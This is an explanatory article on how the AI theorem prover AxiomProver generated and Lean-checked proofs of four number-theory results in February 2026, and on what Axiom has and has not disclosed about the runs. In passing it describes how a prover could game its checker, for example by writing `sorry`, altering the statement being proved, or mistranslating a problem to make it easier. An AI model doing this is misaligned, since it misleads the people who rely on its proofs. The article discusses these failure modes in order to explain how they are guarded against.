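# How AxiomProver generated and checked its four proofs of February 2026

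## The four results and what a Lean proof is

AxiomProver is an AI system that proves mathematical theorems, made by Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California. A user gives it a statement in ordinary mathematical language, and it tries to return a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In early February 2026 the company posted four research papers whose central proofs came from AxiomProver. Two are dated 3 February, and Axiom Math's *Proof of Concept* (2026), a post on the company's website, announced one of the proofs on 5 February. By 7 February Lean users had noticed all four papers and were debating how much the announced result mattered in the thread *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, which Nguyễn (2026) started with a question.

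Carina Hong founded Axiom in March 2025, less than a year before the proofs, after leaving a doctoral programme at Stanford, and the company raised 64 million dollars that September (Ngo, *Who is Carina Hong, the 24-year-old Stanford dropout drawing Big Tech talent*, 2025). By December it had 17 employees, many of them from research groups at Meta and Google. One of its researchers, François Charton, had been applying machine learning to mathematics since 2019, at first to problems with known answers (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). The number theorist Ken Ono took leave from the University of Virginia to become Axiom's founding mathematician, a move he discusses in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). He co-wrote all four papers, which present their results as test cases for a system still under development.

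### The four problems

The Chen–Gendron conjecture came out of geometry. Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron were studying k-differentials, objects that give a surface a flat metric with cone-shaped points, and wanted to compute an odd-or-even invariant of them. For the simplest surfaces their work came down to a claim about whole numbers, which they published as a conjecture in 2022. Take an odd number k, at least 3, and a whole number n such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Now count the pairs of positive whole numbers (b₁, b₂) that meet these conditions:

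- b₁ and b₂ are both at most (k − 1)/2;
- their sum is at least (k + 1)/2;
- b₂ and n·b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k.

According to the conjecture, this count has the same parity as (k + 1)/4 rounded down. For k = 7 the rounded number is 2, so the count should always be even, and for n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 it is 2, 0, 2, 0, 2. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture for every k, which removes the condition from the earlier geometric theorems. The Lean proof covers only one lemma of the argument.

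Fel's conjecture is easiest to approach through coins. With coins worth 3 and 5 a shopper can pay any whole amount except 1, 2, 4 and 7. Mathematicians call the set of payable amounts a numerical semigroup, and the missing amounts its gaps. If one writes down the sum of z^s over all payable amounts s, the infinite sum collapses into a fraction:

$$\frac{1-z^{15}}{(1-z^3)(1-z^5)}$$

The exponents below the line are the coins. The 15 above it appears because five 3s and three 5s make the same amount. With more coins, the numerator has more terms, and its exponents (the "degrees of syzygies") encode finer information about how the coins interact. Leonid Fel used the powers of these exponents to define a sequence of numbers K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, and conjectured an explicit formula for all of them in terms of the gaps and the coin values. For K₀, the formula is the number of gaps plus half of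 one less than the sum of the coin values. For coins 3 and 5, that is 4 + 3.5 = 7.5, and calculating K₀ directly from the exponent 15 also gives 15/2. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for every numerical semigroup and every K.

The third problem is about appending digits to square-free numbers. A whole number is square-free if no perfect square larger than 1 divides it, so 51 = 3 · 17 is square-free and 56, a multiple of 4, is not. Appending a digit to the right of a square-free number sometimes gives another square-free number, as in 5, 51, 519, and sometimes does not. A dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free whichever digit is appended. One example is 231546210170694222. Appending 1 gives a multiple of 11², appending 3 gives a multiple of 7², and each of the other eight digits also gives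 a multiple of some perfect square larger than 1.

About 61 per cent of whole numbers are square-free. If a number's ten extensions were square-free independently of one another, roughly one number in 19,000 would be a dead end. *Dead Ends in Square-Free Digit Walks* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true proportion is about 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 760 million, and gives an exact formula that works in every number base. It turned out that Mirsky had already obtained the result in 1947.

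In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent that is a regular prime. A prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. These numbers are fractions, starting with B₂ = 1/6 and B₄ = −1/30, that appear in formulas for sums of powers and in much of number theory. Many primes are not regular, including 691, which divides the numerator of B₁₂ = −691/2730. *Almost All Primes are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost all primes satisfy a weaker condition, partial regularity, which covers only the Bernoulli numbers with index up to √p/(log p)^α, where α is any fixed number above 1/2.

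"Almost all" means that the share of primes up to X that fail shrinks towards zero as X grows. For large X, there are about X/log X primes up to X, and at most a constant times X/(log X)^(2α) of them fail, where 2α is greater than 1. For p = 691, the shorter test stops at B₁₀ or earlier, so 691 passes it even though it is not regular.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura and four colleagues described Lean in 2015. Like many programming languages, Lean assigns a type to every expression. The expression 7, for example, has the type "natural number". Ordinary compilers use types to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a word. Lean also uses them to check proofs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, called a term, that has that type. A machine can therefore check a proof by checking the term's type, without understanding the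 theorem.

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The name comes first, followed by a colon, the statement (which is the type), the sign `:=`, and the proof (which is the term). Here the term is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the standard proof that a thing equals itself. Lean computes 2 + 2 and gets 4, so both sides are the same number. If the 4 were a 5, `rfl` would not have the required type, and Lean would reject the line.

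A slightly longer example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The brackets introduce four natural numbers and two hypotheses, `ha` (a is twice m) and `hb` (b is twice n). The conclusion is that a + b is twice the sum of m and n. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that build the proof term so that the author doesn't have to write it by hand. The tactic `rw` (rewrite) replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then multiplies out the right-hand side using `Nat.mul_add`, a fact already in Lean's library. Both sides now match. The resulting term is a function that takes four numbers and a proof of each hypothesis and returns a proof of the conclusion.

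Tactics can be elaborate programs, and some have bugs. These bugs do little harm because every finished term goes to the kernel, the small core program of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof. The kernel checks the term from the beginning, whether a mathematician typed it, a tactic assembled it, or a language model generated it after a thousand failed attempts. Lean is useful to an AI company because nobody has to trust the system that produced the proof. Axiom Math counts a proof as finished only once the checker accepts it.

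Mathlib is the community library of definitions and theorems already formalized in Lean, and a proof can use anything in it. Whoever writes the proof has to formalize anything else it needs. Chen and colleagues chose Fel's conjecture partly because they expected that its proof would not need a full formal theory of numerical semigroups, which would have been a large project of its own. Two Lean users in the thread that Nguyễn opened, Adam Topaz and Bryan Wang, later found that the finished proof needs to import only four Mathlib modules directly, including the one on Bernoulli numbers.

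There are two ways for a Lean file to look finished when it is not. One is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An author who writes `sorry` after the `:=` gets a warning but can still use the unproved theorem to prove others. This allows the author to lay out the lemmas first and fill in their proofs later, but a theorem that depends on a `sorry` has not been proved.

The other is an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib relies on three standard ones:

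- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can select an element from any type that has at least one.
- `Quot.sound`: equivalent objects become equal when one groups them into classes.

Most working mathematicians would readily accept all three of Lean's standard axioms. But Lean lets an author declare new axioms, including the very theorem to be proved. A careful reader therefore has Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. For the Chen–Gendron lemma, Chen and colleagues ran this check with AXLE, Axiom's own proof-checking service, and found no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms.

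The mathematics first has to be translated into Lean. Autoformalization means doing this automatically, and AxiomProver does it for both the statement and the proof. In the repository that accompanies the Fel paper, *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*, `problem.lean` contains the Lean version of the statement and `solution.lean` contains the complete proof.

### Fluent proofs and accepted proofs

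A language model can also write a proof in English, which is much easier to read than Lean. Chen and colleagues, who turned AxiomProver's output on regular primes into a paper, describe Lean as "code for a type-checker, not as an explanation for a reader". The trouble with the English version is that a model writes by choosing likely continuations, and a false step can be very likely because it has the right vocabulary and fits its place in the argument.

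The dead-end problem gives an example of such a step. Many readers would not question the sentence "Since the ten extensions are independent, we multiply the probabilities," but it leads to an answer about 40,000 times too large. A Lean version would need a proof that the extensions are independent. They are not, so no term could serve as that proof, and the kernel would reject the argument at that step.

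Human authors make errors of this kind too. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* includes a case from October 2026 in which the company's engineers were formalizing a published proof of a theorem about finite groups and found counterexamples to one of the proof's assertions. The theorem is still known to be true because it has other proofs.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms exactly as stated, barring a fault in the kernel. The kernel cannot check who found the argument, how much of the paper the Lean file covers, whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant, or whether the result was new. The four papers differ on most of these points.

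A Lean file does not show where an argument came from, because Lean would accept the same proof whether AxiomProver found the key idea or a person at Axiom typed it in. Readers have to rely on the company's description of its own runs. For Fel's conjecture, Axiom Math reports that its staff gave no hints, added no lemmas and made no repairs to the proof after starting the system.

The Lean proofs cover different amounts of each paper's argument. In the Fel paper, the Lean proof covers the whole conjecture. In the paper on regular primes, it covers the theorem about almost all primes but none of the consequences for Fermat-style arithmetic, which depend on published theorems by Herbrand, Ribet and Leopoldt. Axiom Math's *Primes* says that the company did not ask AxiomProver to prove those older theorems again. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, the Lean proof covers even less, only a single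 counting identity.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses what the mathematicians meant, because Lean has only the formal version. On Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, since the type has no negative numbers, and 7 / 2 equals 3, since division rounds down. A formula copied symbol by symbol from a paper can therefore become a different claim, which may be false or trivially true. Chen and colleagues explain both conventions. Their formula requires rounding down, and the Lean statement avoids the subtraction problem by converting the counts to integers first. The risk of an unfaithful statement is greater when one system writes both the statement and the proof, since a mistranslation that makes the problem easier also makes the system more likely to find a proof. Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the problem file to check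 that the statement is faithful.

Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem is new, which depends on the existing literature. Chen and colleagues say only that the theorem on regular primes is new to the best of their knowledge, and that its methods are standard for specialists. The dead-end theorem passed every formal check its authors ran, and Mirsky's 1947 proof did not affect whether the Lean file was correct.

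## What Axiom has disclosed about the system's models, search and tools

On 8 January 2026, less than four weeks before the first two papers, Axiom released AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In the announcement, Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company promised a technical report on AxiomProver. Eleven months later the report does not seem to have appeared. It is not among the publications that Axiom Math lists for September to December 2026, or the July to November posts in its *Notes from the frontier*. The nearest substitute is a June paper on AXLE, which covers the company's Lean tools in detail but barely covers the prover.

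The remaining sources are a few phrases in repositories and announcements, and several interviews with Carina Hong, the chief executive. They agree fairly well, but they aren't detailed enough for anyone to rebuild the system. The system was still under development in February, so a remark from March or June may not apply exactly to the February runs.

### Axiom's statements about the design

In the earliest account, Turing Post's interview *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?* (online by January 2026), Hong described a plan for an AI mathematician with a prover, a growing knowledge base of established results, and a "conjecturer" that would give the prover new problems. Autoformalization would connect the parts. No evidence links the conjecturer to the February proofs, for which people supplied the statements.

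*AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math's repository of exam solutions, describes the system as "an autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover for Lean 4.21.0". An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as the Lean compiler and acts on their output. "Ensemble" means that several models or agents contribute, but the description doesn't specify whether they have different jobs or all work on the same goal until one produces a proof that Lean accepts.

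According to the January announcement, AxiomProver did not yet have a geometry engine, a separate program for reasoning about points, lines and circles. It still solved a Putnam problem about circles, with an argument that Axiom's mathematicians could follow only after drawing a diagram. Lean users discussed this in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a thread that Zhao (2026) opened two days after the announcement. Joseph Myers argued there that doing geometry without a special engine could be a useful measure of how general a prover's methods are, since most of mathematics has no such engine and many areas have little material in Mathlib. Myers added that Euclidean geometry is still close to Mathlib's elementary core, so success in it guarantees little about areas further from that core.

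On 5 March, a month after the four papers, Axiom opened AXLE to the public. *Releasing AXLE* (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026) reports that the service had already handled millions of internal requests for training Axiom's own models, for the Putnam run and for work on open conjectures. It names two of the February results, Fel's conjecture and "Partial Vandiver", the theorem on partially regular primes. This is the clearest written confirmation that Axiom trains its own models and used Lean tooling in the February work.

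Hong disclosed the most in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026), a podcast recorded about a week after the AXLE release and published on 3 June. When a host asked whether AxiomProver is a language model, Hong answered that it is an "ensemble system" of several models that Axiom post-trains, together with the AXLE tools. Post-training means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further for a narrower purpose. Axiom tends to start from open-source models, which already handle English and some programming, but Hong did not name any of them.

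Hong said that the system searches for a proof by splitting a goal into subgoals and splitting those again, and that it learns to backtrack. Axiom had found, according to Hong, that using more computation during the search kept helping. (The automatic transcript reads "almost no law", presumably a mishearing of "almost no wall".) Hong also said that the system's proof trees had grown from 40 nodes to 4,000, but did not define a node.

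The published Putnam proofs are consistent with this, since each file divides its argument into between 11 and 78 theorems. But the finished files may omit failed branches, and they do not show whether the system planned the lemmas in advance or separated them out afterwards.

Hong expected the system to do badly in fields such as differential topology, where Mathlib has few of the definitions it needs to build on. The four February problems suit a prover with this limitation because they can all be reduced to statements about whole numbers.

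Hong discussed the choice of search method in another interview, Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, which she gave to an investor in the company some time after the AXLE release. She compared Axiom's approach with AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 Lean prover. AlphaProof and a companion geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

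AlphaProof uses a form of tree search. Each tactic turns one proof state, a list of what remains to be proved, into another, so the possible proofs form a tree. Monte Carlo tree search extends this tree step by step, estimates how promising each new state is, and searches the most promising branches more. A hard theorem may need an enormous number of steps. Hong called the method expensive for a start-up and doubted that it was the only way.

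Axiom's alternative mixes formal and informal reasoning. Hong cited a published recipe called "Draft, Sketch, and Prove", in which a model writes a proof in ordinary language, turns it into a Lean outline with gaps, and then fills the gaps. Better general-purpose language models help a Lean prover by writing better drafts. Hong also told Turing Post that Axiom's method is a hybrid, again contrasting it with AlphaProof. AxiomProver therefore does not seem to be a copy of AlphaProof. It is much less clear whether it follows the draft-and-sketch recipe closely, since Hong cited the recipe to explain why informal models are useful and did not describe a particular run.

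The June paper, *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), describes tools precisely but provers only in general terms. It lists the results on Fel's conjecture and partially regular primes as "autoformalizations", which would normally mean that a proof already existed and the machine translated it. The February papers, however, credit AxiomProver with finding those proofs. Hong distinguished the two kinds of work in the Madrona interview, counting about seven papers, five in which AxiomProver did the proving and two in which it formalized. Axiom's own people do not always use the word in the same sense, and a single word in a paper about infrastructure is weak evidence against the February accounts, particularly as the system also translates the statement and writes its proofs in Lean.

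Later descriptions are less useful for understanding the February proofs. Kenny Lau's appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026) describes the input and output files of a run in the spring. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reported that staff had directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, producing about 43 million lines of Lean. The project's scale and the amount of human direction make it a poor guide to how many agents worked on Fel's conjecture.

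### How a model learns to write Lean

The published literature describes the general methods but is not evidence about AxiomProver. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, groups techniques by how developers train the models, how the system searches for a proof, and how the agents share tools and feedback. One system can use all three kinds of technique, and by Hong's description AxiomProver does.

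Little Lean code exists for training models. Hong told Turing Post that there were more than a trillion tokens of Python code (a token is a word or piece of a word) and probably only about 10 million of Lean, a ratio of 100,000 to one. Hong did not want to pay experts to write more Lean by hand.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on statements paired with correct proofs so that it learns to produce similar text, whereas reinforcement learning can work from statements alone. In the usual cycle, which Xin and colleagues describe, the model generates thousands of candidate proofs, a checker evaluates each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce proofs like the successful ones. The checker has to be strict, because if it accepts `sorry`, the model will learn to write it.

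Every proof that passes can then become a training example for the next round. Hong described "a little bit of a flywheel" from the data Axiom generates. In their own summary for Latent Space, the hosts likewise argue that training sets of Lean proofs in general can grow without accumulating plausible mistakes.

*OProver* (2026) gives a complete recipe of this type. Its developers first continued the general training of a base model on 65 billion tokens, about 30 per cent of them formal material related to Lean, 40 per cent mathematics, 20 per cent code and 10 per cent long chains of reasoning. They then alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model made several attempts at each theorem, each with a limited number of rounds of repair, and received a reward for each round. The training compared attempts at the same theorem and reinforced those that did better than the model's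 average on it. The developers added new proofs to the dataset and repeated the cycle.

Axiom's training recipe may or may not resemble this one. Hong told Latent Space that there is a standard pipeline for reinforcement learning on formal mathematics and that Axiom tries to innovate on top of it, but did not describe the innovations. Hong also said the company might later consider "mid-training", a further stage of broad training before the specialized one. That sounds like the first step OProver's developers took.

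### From a statement to a finished proof

A trained model rarely gets a hard proof right in one go. What makes the method work is that Lean reports exactly where an attempt failed. Suppose that a model tries to prove the earlier theorem about even numbers with one step missing, so that the last line is only `rw [ha, hb]`. Lean rejects this and, after listing the hypotheses, prints what is still open:

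```text
unsolved goals
⊢ 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n)
```

The program passes the message back to the model. The remaining goal is the distributive law, so the model needs its library name, `Nat.mul_add`. It may produce the name without searching, or it may search for it. It then adds the name to the list and compiles the proof again, this time successfully.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes AxProverBase, a prover built from few parts. A proposer agent writes Lean code and the compiler tests it. When a proof compiles, a reviewer agent checks for cheating, such as a change to the statement being proved. Tools for searching Mathlib improved the results, but much less than two other features of the design. This is somewhat surprising, because much of a Lean proof consists of citing the right lemma.

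Longer proofs need a plan. Take the claim that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive whole numbers. A model can first write an outline:

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : Nat) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  omega
```

The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and `omega` is a tactic for arithmetic with whole numbers. Lean accepts the outline despite the two uses of `sorry`, which confirms that divisibility by 2 and by 3 would be enough before the system has proved either. The system can then give the two gaps to different agents. If a gap is too hard, an agent can write an outline for it too, which is how a proof tree grows.

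AXLE has tools for these steps. `sorry2lemma` turns each gap into a separate lemma with all the information needed to prove it, and can rewrite the original proof to use the new lemma. `merge` combines fragments from different attempts, puts them in the right order, removes duplicates and renames anything that clashes. `repair_proofs` corrects common mistakes using fixed rules, without a language model. According to Xin and colleagues, an attempt may take dozens of rounds, so each tool has to be fast. They present all this as a service for provers in general. Hong counts the AXLE tools as part of AxiomProver, so AxiomProver very likely uses a loop of this sort, but how it orders the steps is a guess.

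Splitting a goal creates a new risk, because the proposed lemma may be false. If the outline had included the claim that 4 divides the product, an agent could have worked on it forever, since the product is 6 for n = 1. A good system looks for counterexamples early and returns to the outline when it finds one. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) describes a theorem-proving contest entry that makes this check a separate step. Its pipeline breaks the theorem into lemmas, checks them for counterexamples, proves each one in isolation, builds whatever the library lacks, and assembles the pieces. Six agents do the mathematical work, while an ordinary program with fixed rules selects which of them runs next.

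AXLE also includes a tool for disproving statements, and AxiomProver can return a refutation. *Formalized $q$-series* (2026), which describes work on a Lean library for identities of the Rogers–Ramanujan type, reports that its authors asked AxiomProver whether a certain subset of a topological ring is always open. AxiomProver answered with a counterexample built from infinitely many copies of the 2-adic numbers. This was after February, and the counterexample does not show how the system found it.

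AxiomProver is unrelated to Ax-Prover, a similarly named system from October 2025. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Ax-Prover*, that system comes from the company Axiomatic AI, working with research institutions that include MIT, and gives general-purpose language models access to Lean tools. AxProverBase, which also has a similar name, relies on general-purpose models too, so its results don't indicate how well AxiomProver performs.

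### Details Axiom has not published

Axiom has not named the base models or given their sizes. It has not said how many agents worked on any of the four problems, how they divided the work, or what rule makes the system switch from one approach to another. The training data are unknown apart from the general statement that Axiom relies heavily on Lean proofs. It is also unclear whether the system used outside commercial models. Hong told Latent Space that informal systems are "also available to us in a way", which could mean that Axiom uses them, for example to draft proofs, or only that it is free to do so.

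The Lean files are valid despite these gaps, but outsiders cannot repeat the search. Nor can they tell how much of the success came from Axiom's specialized training and how much from the division of labour or the amount of computation.

*A Minimal Agent* argues that recent general-purpose models have made special training for Lean much less necessary. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) shows how to test claims about a system's design by running simple loops and elaborate multi-part systems on the same models and accounting for the cost of each. (The "bitter lesson" is the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake hand-built designs.) Nobody outside Axiom can run that comparison on AxiomProver, because its models are not public.

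Even repeated runs of the unchanged system would help, because one success establishes a theorem but doesn't show how reliably the system would find the proof again. In the January thread, Myers suggested that several AI systems make many independent attempts at each competition problem, so that observers could see how often each approach appears and how long it takes. Axiom published one solution to each Putnam problem.

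## What the system was given and what it returned

Each of the four February papers lists the files that AxiomProver received and returned. The inputs were short. A `.tex` file, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, stated the problem in ordinary mathematical prose. A text file called `task.md` usually held the instruction, and a file called `.environment` held the single line `lean-4.26.0`, which set the Lean version. For each documented Lean run, AxiomProver returned a problem file and a solution file for that version.

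The Chen–Gendron case takes up two rows below because the system worked on it in two phases.

| Run | Input | Instruction | What people supplied | Output | Human help, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron, first phase | The conjecture | Exact wording not given | The claim, without context | A reformulation and a reduction to one lemma, in an unstated form | No references or hints about method |
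| Chen–Gendron, second phase | `task.md`, `.environment` | The lemma, in words | The identity to prove | `problem.lean`, `solution.lean` | No feedback, hints or corrections |
| Fel | `Fel_Conjecture.tex`, `task.md`, `.environment` | "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." | Definitions and the conjectured formula | `problem.lean`, `solution.lean` | None after the start |
| Dead ends | `dead-ends.tex`, `task.md`, `.environment` | "Read dead-ends.tex." | The question, without the formula | `problem.lean` (including the formula), `solution.lean` | No further input |
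| Partial regularity, main run | `problem.tex`, `.environment` | No separate task file | The claim, without a value for the constant | `problem.lean`, `solution.lean` | "No human assistance" |

For the Fel run, Axiom Math gave AxiomProver a self-contained list of definitions, from numerical semigroups and their gaps to the polynomials in Fel's conjectured formula. The file also included the formula itself, so AxiomProver had to prove it but did not have to find it.

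The dead-end run was more open because Chen and colleagues asked for the proportion of dead ends in every number base, with a proof, but didn't supply the answer. A Lean theorem needs a definite statement, so AxiomProver had to find a formula and write it into the problem file before it could prove the formula correct.

For this kind of question, a human reader also has to check that the result answers what was asked. A system could define the constant as the limit of the proportion and prove only that the limit exists. Lean would accept that proof, but it wouldn't answer the question. AxiomProver returned a formula, a finite sum of products over the primes, that a person can evaluate to any number of digits.

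Somebody has evidently updated the Fel project since February, so a reader who downloads the files today may not get exactly the text that AxiomProver returned. The paper gives the Lean version as 4.26.0, but the current repository page from Chen and colleagues gives 4.34.0-rc2.

### The two phases of the Chen–Gendron case

Dawei Chen, one of the two mathematicians who posed the conjecture, told Ken Ono about it at the 2026 Joint Mathematics Meetings. In what Chen and colleagues call the discovery phase, they gave AxiomProver only the statement, without the geometry, the 2022 paper or any suggestion of a method.

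AxiomProver reformulated the conjecture in terms of Jacobi symbols, a classical tool of number theory, and reduced it to an explicit identity about sums of rounded-down fractions. According to the authors, this reduction was the key step, and nobody had noticed it before. In the second phase, they asked AxiomProver to verify the identity, Lemma 2.5 of the paper, in Lean.

The second phase is much better documented than the first, and the files the authors list are those of the second phase. For the first, they do not specify whether the output was English prose, Lean code or a mixture, whether it contained a full proof of the reduction or a sketch that people completed, or how many attempts it took. Some of the output was presumably prose, since the paper has no Lean version of the step that uses Jacobi symbols.

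They write that the system received no feedback, hints or corrections while it was producing the two Lean files. This is their most explicit statement about human help, and it too covers only that stage. For the first phase, they describe what they withheld and call the discovery autonomous, but they don't say whether anyone asked a follow-up question.

Someone also had to connect the phases by deciding what to do with the first output and setting the lemma as a new task. The researchers chose not to ask for a Lean proof of the rest of the number theory because it depends on two established lemmas, one due to Eisenstein and one known as Gauss–Schering, that would have taken extra work to formalize. They wanted to test the discovery of new proofs, not to build a library. That is a sensible reason, but it means the kernel checked the identity but not the step that contained the main idea.

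In the second run, AxiomProver unexpectedly proved a slightly stronger result than the conjecture. The task file included the conjecture's condition that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k, but the proof establishes the identity without it. AxiomProver put an underscore in front of the names of these hypotheses, which is Lean's convention for hypotheses that a proof never uses. The authors added a remark about the stronger result to the paper.

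### The extra runs on partially regular primes

Chen and colleagues ran AxiomProver on the theorem about partially regular primes more than once. In the main run, the system had only the problem statement and the version setting. In what they call internal experiments, they gave it additional resources, including a formalization of the prime number theorem (the X/log X estimate for the number of primes up to X) that Alex Kontorovich maintains. AxiomProver did not need the formalization.

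One of these runs improved the theorem. The original statement allows the constant in the bound on failing primes to depend on α, but AxiomProver found that 10 works for every α above 1/2. The authors added this to the paper as a remark and posted the Lean files in a separate folder.

The number 10 makes the bound concrete, but the bound is not very strong for numbers of ordinary size. With α = 1, the share of primes that fail is at most about 10/log X once X is large enough. This bound falls below 10 per cent only when X exceeds roughly 10⁴³.

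The two published runs also used different proofs. In the main run, AxiomProver proved the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a nineteenth-century result that gives the exact denominators of the Bernoulli numbers. In the run that found the constant 10, it proved only an upper bound on those denominators, which was all it needed. The comparison is rare evidence of how much the system's proofs vary between attempts, but it is hard to learn more from it because the inputs differed and the authors do not report how many experiments they ran or whether any failed.

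### What people decided

People chose all four problems with the prover's limits in mind. Chen and colleagues wanted an open problem for which gaps in Mathlib would not be an obstacle, and they gave the same reason for choosing the dead-end problem. Axiom Math wrote in its post about the Fel result that it also wanted a conjecture that was timely, connected to central areas of mathematics, and rigid enough to have a clean formula.

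The conjecture was timely partly because of Ono's own work. Tewodros Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono had recently connected the polynomials in Fel's formula to functions studied by Ramanujan, and had used the connection to prove two other conjectures of Fel's about the polynomials. AxiomProver received the remaining one. Choosing it therefore drew on expert knowledge of a small area, including a good sense of which problem might now be provable.

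Writing the statement was also part of the work. In the same post, Axiom says research problems are often inseparable from their surrounding definitions, notation and context. For the Fel run, people had already extracted the problem and its definitions. AxiomProver still had to translate the definitions into Lean, which is easy to get wrong, but it did not have to find them in Fel's papers or decide which version to use.

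The statement about partially regular primes may contain even more human judgement. Its threshold, α above 1/2, is exactly where the bound on the number of failing primes becomes small compared with the number of all primes, so whoever wrote the statement probably had some idea of how a proof would go. This is a guess, because the paper does not explain where the statement came from, but it does describe the methods as standard for specialists.

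People also misjudged the dead-end question. They assumed that a 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues gave the current state of knowledge, but it did not mention Mirsky's 1947 result. AxiomProver's task did not include checking whether the question was still open.

### What "autonomous" means here

In the Fel announcement, "zero human involvement" applies to the time after the company started the system. Working without help during that time is a real achievement, since AxiomProver had to write the formal statement, invent the intermediate lemmas and produce thousands of small steps that the compiler would accept. The phrase doesn't cover choosing the problem, stating it in words or deciding how much of an argument to formalize. Axiom calls the post a case study of one workflow and says it isn't making a sweeping claim about automating research.

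The word also leaves open what the models had already seen in training. The Chen–Gendron conjecture had been in print since 2022, so a language model trained on a large body of text may well have encountered it, even if nobody put the paper in the prompt. The same is true of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem. When the authors write that AxiomProver "independently derived" the theorem, the safest reading is that it built a Lean proof without being given one. They do not report whether the system could search the web during the runs.

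The lack of human help impressed even Lean users who doubted the importance of the problem. In the thread that Nguyễn started, Kevin Buzzard argued that the result was interesting, however easy the mathematics might look afterwards, because a machine had solved the problem with no human involvement and nobody seemed to have known the answer before. Timothy Chow pointed out that it was unclear whether anyone except Fel had worked on the conjecture, so there was too little evidence to call it hard or easy. Both points seem right, though Buzzard's depends on Axiom's account of the run.

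The most important missing information is how often AxiomProver failed. If a single run on a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success, 60 independent runs have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A company could then truthfully report that nobody helped the system in the successful run, but readers would get a very misleading impression of its reliability. A similar problem arises if a company tries a hundred conjectures and publishes only the four that work. There is no evidence that Axiom did either, but it has not published the figures that would rule them out.

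The Fel and dead-end papers both say that the result confirms the authors' expectation that the problem was within reach. This is true for each problem, but to judge how well the authors predict what AxiomProver can do, we would also need to know about any problems they expected it to solve that it did not.

The Putnam exam was a better test in this respect because other people set the 12 problems and the full list was public. Axiom Math reported that AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days, but there is no such score for research problems.

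### How the procedure changed

Later in 2026, Axiom often gave the system much more material. For *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv*, dated April, the input included a draft of the paper that already contained the proofs, and the instruction was "Prove Theorem 1.2". This was mainly a translation task, though AxiomProver still had to fill in the many details that Lean requires. But Kenny Lau's appendix describes the Lean proof as "produced" from a natural-language statement, nearly the same wording as in the Fel paper, so readers need the list of input files to tell whether the system was given a proof.

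Another change was to let the system assume statements it had not proved. In *ABC Implies That Ramanujan's Tau Function Misses Almost All Primes*, Angdinata, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied which primes appear, up to sign, as values of the tau function, a sequence of whole numbers. They gave AxiomProver the problem statement and the LaTeX sources of three earlier papers. In a file called `requirement.md`, they instructed it to assume two statements whenever necessary: the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c, and a proposition from a paper by Xiong.

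This makes many more problems accessible, because the system no longer has to rebuild everything that Mathlib lacks. However, the Lean proof is conditional, and the result depends on how well people read the literature. In the first version of their paper, Angdinata and colleagues used a weaker form of Xiong's proposition than they needed to. Xiong pointed this out, and the correction reduced their bound on the number of such primes up to X from roughly X^(9/10) to X^(13/22).

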